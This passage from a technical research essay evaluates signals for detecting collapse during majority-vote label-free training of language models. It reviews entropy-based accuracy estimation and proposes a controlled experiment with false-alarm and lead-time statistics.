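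Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. The best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in 9 of 26 declines. They also gave false alarms in two to seven of the 13 runs without a decline, depending on the combination. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe didn't help either, because that checkpoint always came at or after the onset. This typically lowered the score by 0.21, the same as taking the final checkpoint.

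One version of a signal called LiDAR did work, and Kakati found it by accident. LiDAR compares groups of related images. The images in each group were supposed to have the same shape and energy, but Kakati mistakenly kept only the energy the same and varied the shape. With these groups, the best methods flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm in 13 runs. The same methods flagged at most one decline with ordinary groups.

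Building the mistaken groups requires knowing which factors describe shape and which describes energy. Many-answer probes also depend on prior knowledge, of which answers are valid, so the result is encouraging, but only as an analogy, because the encoders produced no answers and used no voting. The successful version of LiDAR also rose during the decline, so a developer who took a higher score to mean improvement would have been wrong.

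Sampling settings can also reverse the direction of a signal. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's default settings penalize repeated tokens, and Srivastava's runs inherited this penalty. In one set of runs, perplexity became 22 times worse and the model used 59% fewer different words, yet collision entropy, a variant that gives common words more weight, rose from 7.62 to 8.13 bits. Without the penalty, it fell from 6.57 to 5.54 bits. Keeping the settings constant across checkpoints would not have prevented this, so a developer should also check which defaults the sampling software applies.

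### Turning entropy into estimated accuracy

With some labelled data, entropy can be used to estimate accuracy. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) summarised each response's token entropies with statistics such as the mean and maximum. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the response was correct, then averaged its predictions over a benchmark to estimate accuracy.

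They tested nine models on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. When they trained the classifier on one easy benchmark and one very hard one, its accuracy estimates on the other eight were off by 3 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points, and training on only one benchmark typically gave errors of 20 to 27 points. The labelled data therefore has to include both easy and hard problems.

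The method works better for groups of responses than for single ones. Some estimates of a model's accuracy on a benchmark were good even when the classifier barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because its errors averaged out.

On open-ended chat, where the target was a score from another language model, the estimates clearly tracked the scores for only four of the nine models, and neither of the two Qwen3 models was among them. This matters because many studies of label-free training use Qwen models.

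All of these tests used finished models. During label-free training, if a classifier has learned to associate low entropy with correct answers, its accuracy estimates would probably rise while the model locked in. The developer could retrain the classifier with fresh labels at each checkpoint, but those labels would already measure accuracy directly. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining the classifier even when only the settings for running the model change.

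He et al. propose using the number of steps before a model collapses under majority voting to predict how much it would gain from training on true labels. This measure requires an answer key, although they say it needs no true labels. They define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires knowing the correct answers. If many-answer probes could identify the same step, the answer key would no longer be needed.

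### A direct test of many-answer probes

A direct test should compare runs that differ in their rewards and outcomes. The experiments by He and colleagues are a good starting point because majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base reliably collapsed within 600 steps with 512 training problems but not with 32. It is also a base model, so its answers should have room to narrow. The seven leading models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested probably have less room, since they gave the equivalent of fewer than 1.5 equally common solutions to problems with up to 355 solutions.

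The test needs three groups of runs, all from the same checkpoint:

| Reward | Training problems | Expected outcome | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 512 | Collapse | Measure how often and how early the probes warn |
| True labels | The same 512 | No collapse | Measure false alarms from ordinary training |
| Majority vote | 32 | No collapse, near-complete agreement | Measure false alarms when agreement rises without collapse |

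The third group is useful because you can't distinguish it from the first by training reward. Agreement among the model's answers keeps rising in both. But the model changes less when it trains on only 32 problems, so the lack of an alarm in those runs is weaker evidence than the lack of one in the true-label runs.

The runs also need to be long. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote and true-label updates were similar early on, so a comparison that stopped after 20 steps could show no difference on the probes even if the probes worked well later.

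The researchers should proceed in this order:

1. Choose the probes, single-answer controls, alarm rule and definitions of failure before training starts.
2. Use some of the seeds to set the alarm thresholds, then freeze the thresholds.
3. Train with the remaining seeds and record any alarms, keeping the true labels hidden from whoever runs the monitor.
4. Reveal the labels and find the step at which each run failed.

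The probe scores should never affect training. The true-label runs need an answer key for their rewards, but the monitor must not have access to it.

Two kinds of failure matter. One is a lasting fall in accuracy on held-out problems, for example to at least five percentage points below the run's best level. The other is lock-in on the training problems, which the researchers can measure as the share of problems on which the model gives the same wrong answer at least 95% of the time. The runs with 32 problems may show lock-in without a lasting fall in accuracy, in which case an alarm could still be a correct warning of lock-in.

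More than one set of held-out problems is necessary because the choice of test material can change which runs count as failures. When Srivastava applied the same perplexity rule to 15 runs of Pythia, a small model, 11 counted as degraded on *Sense and Sensibility* and all 15 on *Moby Dick*.

The probes also need to be tested against simpler warnings, including the number of training steps, token entropy, the majority-vote reward, and answer entropy on the single-answer controls alone. If entropy on the controls gives equally good warnings, there is little reason to build many-answer probes.

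Warnings can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate, since a more sensitive alarm catches more failures by going off more often. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, accepted only detectors that went off in 3% to 7% of healthy cases. No detector qualified on either stock-market data or simulated film recommendations. Mullett's own detector never went off, even in 35,584 cases of collapse among the recommendations. Mullett left language-model training for later work.

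The stock-market data also show why a test needs many healthy runs. There were only 38 healthy cases, so each false alarm added 2.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, and a detector would have been in the accepted range only with exactly two false alarms.

For the proposed test, 20 runs in each group would give a useful first answer. If the alarm never went off in the 20 true-label runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm. If the alarm went off before failure in 15 of 20 collapsing runs, its actual rate of warning before failure could be from about 51% to 91%.

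The compute is modest by the standards of language-model research. A 600-step run with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt generates 153,600 training responses. Sampling 16 responses to each of 200 probes and 200 controls every 50 steps adds 76,800. Many of these would be short answers to factual questions, which should take less compute than mathematics solutions.

A test report should give the lead time for every collapsing run and count missed failures separately. If the alarm came 100 steps early in eight of 20 collapsing runs and never went off in the other 12, the median lead time among successful warnings would be 100 steps, even though most runs had no warning.

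The case for many-answer probes would be strong if the entropy gap fell below its threshold before the majority-vote runs failed, stayed above it in the true-label runs, and gave earlier warning than the simpler signals at the same false-alarm rate. The ModeBench results suggest that the range of answers to the probes could well narrow just as much with true labels, which would make the case weak.
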